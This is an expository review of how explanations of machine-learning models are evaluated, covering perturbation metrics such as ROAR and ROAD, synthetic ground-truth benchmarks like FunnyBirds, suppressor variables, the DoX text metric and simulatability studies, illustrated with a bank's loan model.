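Several familiar methods give the best attribution for a particular choice of I. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which assigns each feature the drop that its removal causes, is best for removing one feature at a time. The two coincide in the example because the product is linear in each feature. The Shapley values are best for one particular weighting of the possible sets of features. Yeh and colleagues treat this as a strength, since one formula covers many methods and new choices of I lead to new ones. However, comparing methods by infidelity may therefore only show which one was built for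 the evaluator's choice of I.

Which average is right depends on the explanandum, not on the mathematics, because the two averages test answers to different questions. An applicant may want to know what would happen if she fixed one problem and left the other alone. Removing one feature at a time tests this, and the gradient correctly shows that fixing either problem would reverse the refusal. She may instead want to know how much of the difference between her and an applicant with no problems is due to debt and how much to income. The attributions must then add up to 1. The gradient's add up to 2, an error that only removing both features reveals.

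Credit law does not settle the matter either. Shanklin and colleagues report that lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the official interpretation of the law does not require any single method for selecting the reasons.

### Inputs the model was never trained on

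The main objection to perturbation metrics is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. An image with half its pixels set to grey does not look like an ordinary photograph. If the evaluator sets the debt in a loan application to zero, the application may still list monthly repayments of 900 dollars. When the model's output changes, the metric cannot distinguish the effect of the missing information from the effect of the unusual input.

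In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a network that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

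Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour. Do this separately for the top 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

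The team used a small artificial dataset to show why they thought retraining was necessary. It had 16 features, of which 4 were informative, and they ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features and started removing the informative ones.

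They then applied ROAR to 18 versions of common explanation methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food. This required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. They also failed to beat an edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

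### A retrained model is a different model

ROAR makes the altered inputs familiar by training a new model on them. The heatmap explains a prediction of the original model, θ in the triple (θ, x, y), but the accuracy in step 4 is that of a new network with different parameters. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information.

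Redundant information is a serious problem for the second half of this reply. The earlier model outputs the bank's record of missed payments and ignores the credit bureau's identical copy, so an attribution that gives the bank's record all the weight is correct. But if the evaluator removes that record and retrains, the new model learns to use the bureau's copy and is just as accurate. Removing only the bureau's copy doesn't reduce accuracy either. ROAR therefore gives the same result for the correct attribution and for the exactly wrong one, which gives the bureau's copy all the weight. Accuracy falls only when both records are removed, regardless of which was ranked higher.

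Pixels are highly redundant because neighbouring ones are usually similar. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs, accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Because of such redundancy, Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal and expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed. The drop would show that a group of features is redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

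Some redundancy is in the model rather than the data, and skipping retraining does not solve that problem. A bank that refuses applicants with either a debt problem or an income problem will still refuse an applicant who has both if only one is removed. An evaluator who removes one feature at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Removing features in groups reveals their effect. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information.

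*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) points out that the accuracy of the retrained network in ROAR depends on how much information about the correct label remains in the altered images. That amount depends on the data and on which pixels are removed, so the original model affects it only through the heatmaps. The paper gives an example with two features, where the first is identical to the label and the second is random. A method that marks the first feature for some models and the second for others leaves the label visible whenever it marks the second. Replacing its output with one that always marks the first feature improves the ROAR result, even though the new output contains no information about the model.

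In the loan case, if debt is the best single predictor of default and no other feature duplicates it, a method that returns "debt" for every applicant can do well on ROAR even if the bank's model relies on postcodes. ROAR is therefore better for identifying which features carry information about the outcome than which ones a given model used. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it tests whether a ranking is true to the data.

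### Filling in the removed pixels

In 2022, Rong and colleagues identified another problem with retraining. If a heatmap marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour. A retrained network can learn to recognise birds from the patch's shape, so its accuracy stays high and the heatmap scores badly even though it is correct. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in each removed pixel with a value estimated from the surrounding ones. This makes the patch harder to see and the image less strange, so the evaluator can test the original network without retraining it.

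ROAD leaves at least one bias in place. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps before scoring them. They used either a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring values, or max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. They made 81 comparisons for each type of blurring, covering three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap (including random and edge-detector controls) and three levels of removal.

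| Metric | Max-pooling improved the result | Gaussian filter improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts include small improvements, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, were inconclusive, but the pattern is consistent. A simpler experiment suggests the cause. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random and retraining left an accuracy of 71 per cent, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left 28 per cent. Neither choice used any information from a model. Blurred heatmaps produce more solid blocks, which take away whole parts of the bird, whereas scattered gaps leave its outline and colours recognisable.

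The same bias may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. Their heatmaps may still be right, because a network may well rely on whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the heatmaps are alongside the ROAR results, so readers can see whether smoothness alone could explain a ranking. As a further control, researchers could compare each heatmap with a random one of the same smoothness.

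Filling in pixels realistically also changes what the metric measures, because estimating a pixel from its neighbours is close to applying the conditional rule. For the two missed-payment records, the table compares the interventional Shapley values (0.5, 0) and the conditional ones (0.25, 0.25) with the expected drop in output under each rule. Each error is the average of the squared errors from removing the first record, the second and both.

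| Rule for missing records | Drop without the bank's record | Drop without the bureau's copy | Drop without both | Error of (0.5, 0) | Error of (0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

Each attribution scores best under the rule that defines it. The conditional rule avoids impossible applicants, but it also restores the bank's record from the bureau's copy, so removing the bank's record has no effect even though the model uses it. An evaluator who wants to know which record the model uses therefore has to test the model on some unrealistic applicants.

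In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the existing network on inputs with randomly chosen gaps and limits how much the evaluator removes at a time, so that the test inputs resemble ones the network has seen. Because the gaps in training are random, the network cannot learn to use the shape of a particular method's heatmaps as a cue, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to compare all the methods. It still differs from the original network, although less than one trained from scratch does. A bank could remove that difference by training its model with random gaps from the start and using that model for both its decisions and the evaluation. Applications with missing entries would then resemble the model's training inputs.

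## Can an explanation be checked against a known correct answer?

Perturbation metrics check an explanans indirectly, through what it implies about the model's outputs. It would be simpler to compare an explanans with the correct answer. Researchers test image classifiers this way, by comparing a classifier's labels with those that people gave the same photographs beforehand. In XAI, ground truth means a correct explanans that is known independently.

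Freiesleben and König object that XAI took over benchmarks from machine learning without the ground truth that makes them meaningful. Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's outputs. They say researchers often pick a formal property, design a method that does well on it, and then score other methods on the same property, even though those were designed for different purposes. They regard the results as advertising. In their view, researchers should either give up benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or score an explanation by how well it serves its purpose, which brings back a kind of ground truth.

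Many researchers have looked for a substitute for the missing correct answer. They have used human annotations, data built so that the relevant features are known, and models simple enough to read.

### Human annotations

When an explanans is checked against annotations, people first mark the parts of an input they consider relevant, and the score measures how much the explanans overlaps with what they marked. One common measure, intersection over union, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose a loan officer marks debt, income and missed payments as the reasons for a refusal. An explanans that lists the same three features scores 1, and one that lists debt and postcode scores 1/4. If the model actually relied on debt and postcode, the second explanans is accurate but scores lower than the first.

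A good score therefore shows that an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that people can both accept wrong explanations and reject correct ones. For example, an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a statistical pattern that nobody knows about yet. Annotations would be better evidence about the model if nothing outside the marked area could help it predict, but this is rarely true of photographs, where the background can also be informative, as water is for identifying a duck.

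### Data with planted answers

An evaluator can also generate the data from a rule she wrote, so she knows which features determine the outcome. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) proposed building datasets from known equations and used three of them to test LIME.

*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) provides known correct answers for tables with 48 features and 10,000 rows. Each of its twelve rules links the outcome to between one and ten features. A dataset combines several rules, each of which sets the outcome for some of the rows, and a separate file records which features determined each row's outcome. The score averages three measures: how many of these features the explanans includes, how well it leaves out others, and whether it ranks these features in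 the right order. To check the score, Moustafa deliberately corrupted the recorded answers and confirmed that the score fell. Moustafa has not yet published results for any explanation method.

The recorded answer describes how the outcome arose, but a model trained on the data may predict it in another way. Suppose repayment in an artificial dataset depends only on debt, but postcode is closely correlated with debt. A model could learn to use postcode, and an explanans that correctly reported this would include none of the features that determine repayment. The problem is worse when the model predicts badly, because it has not learned the rule. Moustafa trained a model on each of 4,082 candidate datasets and chose 11 that range from the best predicted to the worst. The overall score gives more weight to the more complex datasets. These are presumably the badly predicted ones, where the recorded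 answer is least likely to describe the model.

Researchers also have to check that the planted answer is right. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) describes artificial images with a known importance for every pixel, and supports these values by showing that LIME gives very similar ones. Using the images to test LIME would therefore be circular. A method that disagreed with LIME would also score worse, even if it was right.

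### Models simple enough to read

If the model is a short formula or a list of rules, the evaluator can read what it computes and compare the explanans with that. This removes the doubt about what the model learned. However, a method that recovers the weights of a formula with five terms may fail on a network with millions of parameters. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, add that hand-written rules can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. They can't test Grad-CAM, which needs access to the internals of a neural network.

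Knowing the formula also doesn't settle which attribution is correct. In the earlier linear model, the correct number for an applicant's debt could be 0.01 (the effect of one more percentage point) or 0.20 (the effect of her difference from the average applicant). An evaluator has to choose which of these effects is the explanandum before marking either number wrong.

### A feature that only removes noise

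Haufe and colleagues argue that even a two-term formula can mislead people who read it. Suppose that the outcome z is 1 or −1, and that noise d disturbs its measurement. Feature one is z + d. Feature two is d alone, so it contains no information about the outcome. The best model subtracts one from the other:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

Let d be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the value of z. Feature two alone predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. Feature one alone can predict it correctly two thirds of the time, because the values 1 and −1 can each come from either outcome. Together, the two features always predict it correctly. Statisticians call feature two a suppressor variable because it improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature.

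Haufe and colleagues give a realistic example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to determine whether her reading is high for her age. The model therefore gives age a weight, although age is unrelated to the disease.

The table shows what several methods return for the input (−1, −2), where z is 1 and d is −2.

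| Method | Quantity | Feature one | Feature two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | Share of the difference from the average output | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley values, conditional | Share of the difference from the average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Share of the difference from the baseline output | −1 | 2 |
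| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation test | Rise in the average squared error over all inputs | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output over all inputs | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | How much the average output varies with the feature | 0.58 | 0 |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for these methods in a more general case, where the two features contain correlated, normally distributed noise. The same methods gave the suppressor importance, as did LIME and also partial dependence plots (which show how the average output changes with a feature). Pattern and FIRM again gave it none. One variant of Shapley values, which divides up the model's goodness of fit instead of its output, also gave it none.

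Ranking the features and keeping only the top ones would not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. In the table, the noise already has a larger interventional Shapley value than the measurement.

They attribute the success of Pattern and FIRM to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole reason, since conditional Shapley values also use these correlations and still give the suppressor half the credit. Pattern and FIRM examine each feature separately, and feature two, the suppressor, carries no information about the output by itself. Conditional Shapley values also count the information feature two adds once feature one is known.

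### The case for formal correctness

From this example, Haufe and colleagues draw a requirement that they call the statistical association property. If a method gives feature j importance, then that feature must have a statistical association with the outcome Y:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the uses people have in mind. A scientist looking for disease-related genes doesn't want to pursue one that the model uses only to correct for noise. A doctor who follows a counterfactual explanation and changes a suppressor will change the model's prediction, but not the patient's health. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model may be using sex to remove its influence from another feature.

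Perturbation tests do not detect the problem. Removing feature two in the example and retraining lowers the best possible accuracy from 100 to 67 per cent, so an explanans that gives it importance looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these metrics have the same limitation as the methods they evaluate.

Haufe and colleagues think the underlying problem is how researchers develop explanation methods. Someone invents an algorithm and shows that it gives appealing results on a few datasets, but never states what problem it solves. The inventors of LIME, for example, did not define which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and design a method for it. Researchers would then test the method by mathematical analysis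 and on data with known answers, and improve secondary qualities such as robustness last.

In one of their examples, Karimi and colleagues studied the advice a rejected loan applicant needs. They defined the problem as finding the smallest set of actions that would change the model's decision, given how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. This precise definition let them prove that a general solution requires perfect knowledge of those effects, which people rarely have. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

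The statistical association property is less convincing as a definition of importance. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of the outcome, so a method with the property would have to assign zero importance to both, even though together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear case and that interactions between features need further work. Unless someone extends the property to groups of features, it would rule out some correct answers along with the misleading ones.

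### Correct about the model, wrong about the outcome

The suppressor result can also be read as a success for the methods it is used to criticise. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. If the explanandum is the model's function, feature two should receive nonzero importance, because raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. A method that gave it zero would be wrong about the model. The nonzero importance is wrong only as a statement about the outcome, so the correct answer depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data.

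Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know which features the model uses, including suppressors. But they argue that this knowledge is not enough for most other purposes, because it does not explain why the model uses a feature.

The hiring example shows that an auditor may need both answers. If the model uses sex only to correct another feature, its predictions may be independent of sex across all applicants. Yet changing only the entry for sex on one application changes its score. An attribution of zero for sex would hide this effect, while a large one could wrongly suggest that the model disadvantages women. A single number cannot be the correct answer to both questions, so a benchmark's designers have to state which one they are asking.

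### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, took the correct answers mainly from the model. They drew artificial birds with five parts: a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The parts come in several versions, which allow 2,592 combinations, and they used 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

Because a program draws the birds, it can leave out a beak and show the background behind it. Hesse and colleagues also removed parts from many training images, so that a bird without a beak was not new to the network. This avoids the strange inputs that trouble most perturbation metrics. The correctness score works as follows:

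1. Remove one part and record how far the network's score for the correct species falls. Repeat this for each part.
2. Add up the heatmap's values within each part.
3. Compute the rank correlation ρ between the two lists, average it over the test images, and rescale it to (1 + ρ) / 2.

A score of 1 means the heatmaps always ranked the parts correctly, and 0.5 means no correlation. The table gives the results for four methods on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. RISE hides random regions of an image and records how the output changes.

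| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The best score among the 24 combinations of network and method was 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. On ResNet-50, all four methods scored close to 0.5. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but do not reliably show how important each one is.

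The answer key has its own weakness, which they acknowledge. Removing one part at a time assumes that the network treats each part separately. If a beak and a tail are each enough for the network's classification, the key would miss both, because removing one leaves the other in place. The same problem arises with the bank that refuses applicants for either of two problems.

Another of their scores uses planted answers. Since they know all 50 species, they can list the sets of parts that are enough to identify each one, and a network that is nearly always right must use at least one of these sets. An explanans is scored by its overlap with the set it matches best. This is more careful than assuming that the network uses every planted feature, but it can be too generous. If the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet, an explanans consisting of the wings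 and feet gets full marks even when the network used only the beak and tail.

Known parts can also be used to test explanations other than heatmaps. The network ProtoPNet explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the image with a similar-looking patch from the training data. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of these pairs and found that only 510 had a bird part in common. About a quarter of the patches in the test images touched no part of the bird.

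### A benchmark for images, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For tables they used three features between 0 and 1, with the outcome depending on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

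0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

They trained one model on each kind of data and tested nine explanation methods. They measured a component's true importance by how far the model's output changed when they altered that component, either by removing a part of the bird or by lowering one feature in the table by 0.01.

One of their scores, similarity, compares how the explanans and the true answer distribute importance. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each component, so a perfect match scores 1. If the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the explanans gives 0.5 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. KernelSHAP in the table is the version of SHAP that uses only inputs and outputs.

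| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The differences between methods for silhouettes mean little, because the scores varied far more from image to image. A second score, which measures how well a method separates important places from randomly chosen ones, reversed part of the order. LIME came last on similarity but first on this score, with 0.93, while the gradient got 0.50, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME gave the background little importance because it worked with whole regions of the image, but that it still misjudged the parts of the bird.

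The answer key made the gradient's apparent win for tables, at 0.98, almost inevitable. The effect of a step of 0.01 is nearly the same as the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline instead measures how much each feature contributes to the difference in output from an input of zeros.

For example, suppose the model's output is the sum itself and the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients would return exactly the three terms of the sum, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09. But the sine curve is almost flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step barely changes the output, and the answer key gives feature one about 1 per cent of the importance. Integrated Gradients would get a similarity of only 0.36, even though it correctly measures how much each feature contributes to the sum. The benchmark can therefore show which methods measure the effect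 of a small change, but not that the others are inaccurate.

### Do the rankings carry over to real data?

Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", citing several results that agree with earlier work. For example, Integrated Gradients performed well among gradient-based methods, and ProtoPNet produced poor matches, as a study with human participants had also found. But discarding the signs of Integrated Gradients slightly lowered its overall score, whereas earlier tests on pixels had favoured doing so. They did not compare rankings of the same methods on artificial and real images, which would be difficult because the real images would need an answer key too.

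Benchmark results give reason to doubt that a ranking of explanation methods will hold elsewhere. On FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM has the best correctness score of the four methods for VGG16, Integrated Gradients for ResNet-50 and RISE for the transformer. The order for ResNet-50 is uncertain because the scores are close and retraining a network changed correctness by up to 0.03 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked. But the change between VGG16 and the transformer is larger than that. If the order depends on the network even when the birds stay the same, there is little reason to expect it to hold for X-rays or loan applications. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise found no method that did well on all three kinds of data, and they recommend synthetic tests to complement evaluation in real applications.

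Some researchers have built a known correct answer into real data. Haufe and colleagues describe a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so the anatomy was real and the position of each lesion was known. A classifier trained on such scans can still use something other than the lesion, and artificial lesions may be easier to detect than real ones.

A method's failures on a benchmark generalize to other settings better than its ranking does. Haufe and colleagues value benchmarks mainly as a source of counterexamples, because a single wrong answer disproves the claim that a method is always right. The suppressor is a counterexample to the claim that a high SHAP value reveals a feature related to the outcome, however well SHAP does elsewhere. A bank could also use planted answers to test its explanation method. It could train a copy of its model on past applications altered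 so that the outcome depends on postcode, confirm by changing postcodes that the copy uses them, and see whether the method reports this. If the method names debt instead, the bank should not rely on it to rule out postcode discrimination. If it names postcode, the bank has learned that the method can detect this fault in a model much like its own.

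## Can an explanation be scored by what it lets people work out?

An explanans can match the model perfectly and still be useless to its reader, as a printout of every weight in the bank's network would be. Some researchers therefore score an explanans by what people can do with it. One way is to have a program estimate how many questions a text answers. Another is to give people a task, such as predicting the model's next decision, and measure how well they do.

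### Explaining as answering questions

Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose a score for texts called the Degree of Explainability (DoX). They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering a question with the intention of making someone understand. Not every answer is an explanation. If someone asks "How are you doing?", "I am good" explains nothing, while "I am happy because a journal accepted my paper" also gives the reason.

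A program cannot measure an intention, but it can estimate whether a text also answers other basic questions about its subject, such as why, how, what and when. Sovrano and Vitali call these archetypal questions, and on their account a text explains more if it answers them. This substitute leaves out much of Achinstein's view, including the intention. It also leaves out the listener, so a text gets the same score whether a banker or a child reads it. Sovrano and Vitali allow for this by calling the quality "explainability", meaning the potential of information to be used for explaining.

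Sovrano and Vitali also draw on Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, as when physicists replaced "warm" with "temperature". The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one that most uses carry over, and fruitful, meaning useful in many other contexts. In DoX, exactness corresponds to how well each passage answers a question, similarity to how much of the text concerns the explanandum, and fruitfulness to the range of questions answered. The connection is loose, since Carnap was writing about concepts, not explanations of events, and Sovrano and Vitali say they use "exactness" in a different sense. Carnap did not include truth among his criteria, and Sovrano and Vitali treat truth and explainability as separate qualities. Hempel and Oppenheim, by contrast, had made truth a condition of an adequate explanans.

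### Computing the score

The calculation has six steps:

1. Someone lists the aspects of the explanandum that need explaining, such as "debt" and "income".
2. A program combines each aspect with a set of standard questions. Eight are simple, such as "why" and "how", and 17 are more specific, such as "what is the result" and "instead of what".
3. The program splits the text into short clauses, called details, and finds those that mention each aspect.
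4. A language model turns each question and each detail into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of the two vectors gives the detail's pertinence to the question, from 0 to 1.
5. The program drops details that nearly repeat a more pertinent one, and ignores any pertinence below a threshold t.
6. It adds up the remaining values for each question about each aspect, and averages these sums.

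If qₐ is question q applied to aspect a, and p(d, qₐ) is the pertinence of detail d, then

DoX = average over q and a of Σ p(d, qₐ), for details d about a with p(d, qₐ) ≥ t

Suppose the bank's letter reads: "We refused your application because of your debt. Your debt raised your refusal score by 0.4." The aspects are debt and income, the only questions are "why" and "how", and t is 0.5. The language model might return these values:

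| Detail | "Why debt?" | "How debt?" |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refused the application because of debt | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Debt raised the refusal score by 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the values that reach 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The letter doesn't mention income, so both sums for income are 0. The score is the average of 1.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which is 0.55.

A sentence about income would raise the score, but so would another sentence about debt, because the sums have no upper limit. Sovrano and Vitali defend using sums by pointing out that averaging over details would make it impossible to compare a short text with a longer one. The score therefore favours long texts, unlike metrics of parsimony, which favour short ones.

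### Tests on a loan model and a heart model

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on two demonstration systems. One decides on loans and lists the factors an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. The other predicts the risk of heart disease and uses a version of SHAP to show how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. They used two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), to rate pertinence.

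| Text | Aspects taken from | Loans, MiniLM | Loans, USE | Heart, MiniLM | Heart, USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The system's purpose | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Prediction and explanans | The system's purpose | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Prediction and explanans | A quiz | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus web pages | A quiz | 7.45 | 6.41 | 8.65 | 9.03 |

The rise from the first row to the second was almost guaranteed because the list of aspects included things that only the explanans covered, such as the relative importance of each factor. Sovrano and Vitali themselves call this comparison naive.

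The last two rows come from a test with people, which reused two earlier user studies. In one, 103 people recruited online used the loan system. 51 of them saw only the prediction and the explanans, while the other 52 could also click on terms to read passages from 58 web pages about credit. In the other study, 89 students used the heart system, either alone or in one of three versions that added material from 103 web pages. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz.

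People with the web pages did better on the questions whose answers were not in the explanans. For the loan system, the p-value was 0.007, and the reported statistic implies that someone with the extra pages would outscore someone without them about two times in three, counting a tie as half a win. For the heart system, the three p-values were 0.0002, 0.003 and 0.02.

These differences are real, but they only weakly support DoX. The comparison covered five of the seven loan questions and 15 of the 18 heart questions, and on all of them only one side had been given the answers. Sovrano and Vitali also took the aspects for DoX from the quiz, so the score counted passages about the quiz topics, and the quiz tested people who had access to those passages.

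In many of the questions, the explanandum had shifted from the model's prediction to heart disease in general. Someone with medical knowledge could answer "What is LDL?" and "What are the symptoms of high blood pressure?" without knowing why the model rated a patient as medium risk.

Sovrano and Vitali also correlated DoX with the quiz results. The correlation was 0.62, with a p-value of 0.38, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. These figures are consistent with a comparison of only four data points, too few to show much either way. Yet in their introduction, they write that the experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirmed the hypothesis that DoX measures explainability. They later recommend DoX more cautiously, as a cheap early test that cannot fully replace user studies.

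The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. An earlier version of the paper, *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021), reported a score of 18.75 for the loan text with web pages, using MiniLM. After an update that removed repeated details more thoroughly, the same text scored 7.45. The order of the texts stayed the same, but if a regulator had required a minimum score of 10, this text would have passed before the update and failed after it. Sovrano and Vitali hope that DoX can help check whether companies meet legal duties to explain automated decisions, but acknowledge that nobody knows what the threshold should be.

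### A text that answers every question wrongly

Suppose the bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode and ignored her debt. The letter that cites her debt would then be false, but its DoX would still be 0.55, because the calculation doesn't use the model. An accurate letter that named only her postcode would score 0, because postcode is not on the list of aspects.

A better list would not solve the problem if it came from a faulty explanation method. To check whether a text gives the main features behind a decision, Sovrano and Vitali suggest taking the list from a method such as SHAP. If the method wrongly lists debt as a main feature, a letter that repeats the mistake will score well. Removing repeated details is also risky. "Debt raised your score" and "debt lowered your score" differ by one word, so the program could treat them as duplicates and keep the false one.

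Sovrano and Vitali accept the general objection. They say that DoX assumes the information is correct and that evaluators should always combine it with a metric of correctness. Used this way, DoX measures coverage. It can show that a letter never mentions income, or that a hospital's leaflet doesn't explain what a risk score means, but only if somebody put those aspects on the list.

### Predicting what the model will do

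Tests of performance bring the model back in. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanans can predict the model's outputs. In a forward test, people see an input and predict the output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its output and explanans, and predict what the model would do if the input changed in some way. The score is the gain over people who had no explanans:

gain = accuracy with the explanans − accuracy without it

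The subtraction matters because prediction can be easy without an explanation. If the bank's model refuses 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always answers "refuse" is right 80 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 84 per cent with an explanans may therefore be a gain of only 4 points.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an early experiment that dealt with several such problems. An explanans can give away the output, as a letter that begins "We refused you because" does. In the forward test, people therefore studied explanations for some inputs, then predicted the model's outputs for other inputs without seeing explanations. People can also predict well by giving the answer they think is true, because a good model usually gives it too, so Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong.

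The experiment compared LIME with four other kinds of explanans: rules, series of changed inputs that lead to a different output, similar examples from the data, and a combination of all of these. The models classified short texts or rows of a table. Clear improvements were rare, but LIME helped people predict the model's outputs for tables, and similar examples helped in the counterfactual tests. The experiment is old and its models were small, but its design is still a good standard for such tests.

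A simulatability test can expose a false explanans, but only if it includes enough cases where the false explanans and the true one predict different decisions. Suppose the model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, and for 90 per cent of applicants this gives the same result as refusing everyone with high debts. Over 20 ordinary applications, people who believe the model uses debt will predict 18 decisions correctly on average, while people who know it uses postcodes will predict all 20. A small study could miss that difference. If the evaluator picks only applicants for whom the two rules give different results, the scores are 0 and 20.

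### Spotting errors and making decisions

Someone who can predict a model's outputs does not necessarily notice when they are wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw a model's estimates of the prices of New York flats. Some participants also saw the model's formula, and the model used either few features or many. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw the formula were worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An evaluator who measured only simulatability would have recommended showing the formula to people whose job was to catch errors.

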